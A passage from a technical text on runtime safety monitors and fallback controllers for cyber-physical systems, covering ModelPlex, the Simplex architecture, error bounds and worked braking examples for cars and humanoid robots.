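With B = 1 m/s, this is 6.1% after 1,000 steps. The argument does not rely on exchangeability, so it still holds when the controller, the road or the machine changes.

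But it limits only the long-run miss rate, and the misses can cluster when they are most dangerous. During an hour of steady motorway driving, the errors are small and the bound shrinks to nearly zero. If the driver ahead then brakes hard and the model's error jumps to 0.5 m/s on each step, the bound rises by only 0.095 m/s per step and takes six steps to catch up. The safety margin is too small for the first 0.6 seconds. Setting a fixed minimum for the bound, based on recorded emergency stops, would reduce this problem.

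### Verified monitors and fallback controllers

A program that checks the machine can contain mistakes or check the wrong condition. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) address this with ModelPlex, a method that derives the check from the safety proof. It produces a formula for testing whether the real system fits the verified model, and a proof that the formula is correct.

The formula checks whether any run of the verified model leads from the previous measurement to the new one. If one does, the safety proof covers what the machine has just done. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) use the example of a system that follows ẋ = x² + x. A change from 2 to 3 fits this equation, but no decrease from 2 does, however much time passes between measurements. Their later work also allows for sensor errors and for actuators that do not carry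 out commands exactly.

If the safety rule is that two cars must stay a foot apart, the derived check compares the gap between them with the stopping distance, which depends on speed. A program that checked the rule directly, waiting for the gap to reach a foot, would often act too late to avoid a collision.

When a check fails, a simple, trusted controller takes over from the more capable one, an arrangement that goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares Simplex with ModelPlex, whose monitors are proved correct and check the whole model, including the physics, as well as the controller's decisions.

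What a fallback can achieve depends on whether the fault lies in the controller's decision or in the model of the physics. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 116 metres away, its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. If the car holds its speed for one more step and then brakes, it needs 3 + 112.5 = 115.5 metres to stop, so the monitor can allow the command. If a neural controller asks to accelerate at 2 m/s² for that step, the car will need about 117 metres. The monitor can reject this command before it reaches the engine and apply the brakes instead. Mitsch and Platzer prove that replacing a bad command in time keeps the system safe, provided the physics behaves as modelled.

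*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) requires every proposed action to be safe and to leave the fallback feasible before it is admitted. This condition does not depend on how the controller chose the action, so the controller can be a large, unverified network.

### What a check after the fact cannot prevent

A wrong command can be stopped, but a wrong model can be detected only from what the machine has already done. For this case, Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over at the start of the step on which the model failed, but that step is over by the time the measurement arrives.

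Suppose the car's monitor uses a full-braking deceleration of 6 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 75 metres from 30 m/s. The car starts to brake 80 metres from the obstacle, but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the car has lost 0.4 m/s instead of 0.6, and the monitor correctly reports a violation. But the car needs 112.5 metres to stop from where it began braking, and it has no stronger fallback. The warning came about 30 metres too late, although the monitor could hardly have given it sooner.

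Engineers can prevent this only by allowing for the wet road before braking starts, either by including it in W or by measuring the grip with gentle braking beforehand. So a monitor still needs a valid error bound that covers at least the next step and the whole fallback manoeuvre. This bound can be much easier to establish than one for the whole range of operation, because a simple fallback visits fewer states and engineers can test it repeatedly.

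A humanoid robot that freezes in the middle of a stride falls over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies which states allow a successful emergency stop. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, train a monitor to predict unrecoverable falls early enough for a fallback to act. They warn that learned monitors can overestimate the robot's ability to recover in unfamiliar situations, since the training data seldom cover the full boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. Their method explores states where the monitor's predictions are uncertain and avoids those it classifies as unrecoverable with high confidence.

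*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes monitors that compute reachable sets during operation and switch to a fallback controller when a set includes a dangerous state. These sets are larger than the true ones, so the monitors often switch too early, which limits where the main controller can be used. A tighter error bound reduces these unnecessary switches, but if it is too tight, the monitors will sometimes switch too late.
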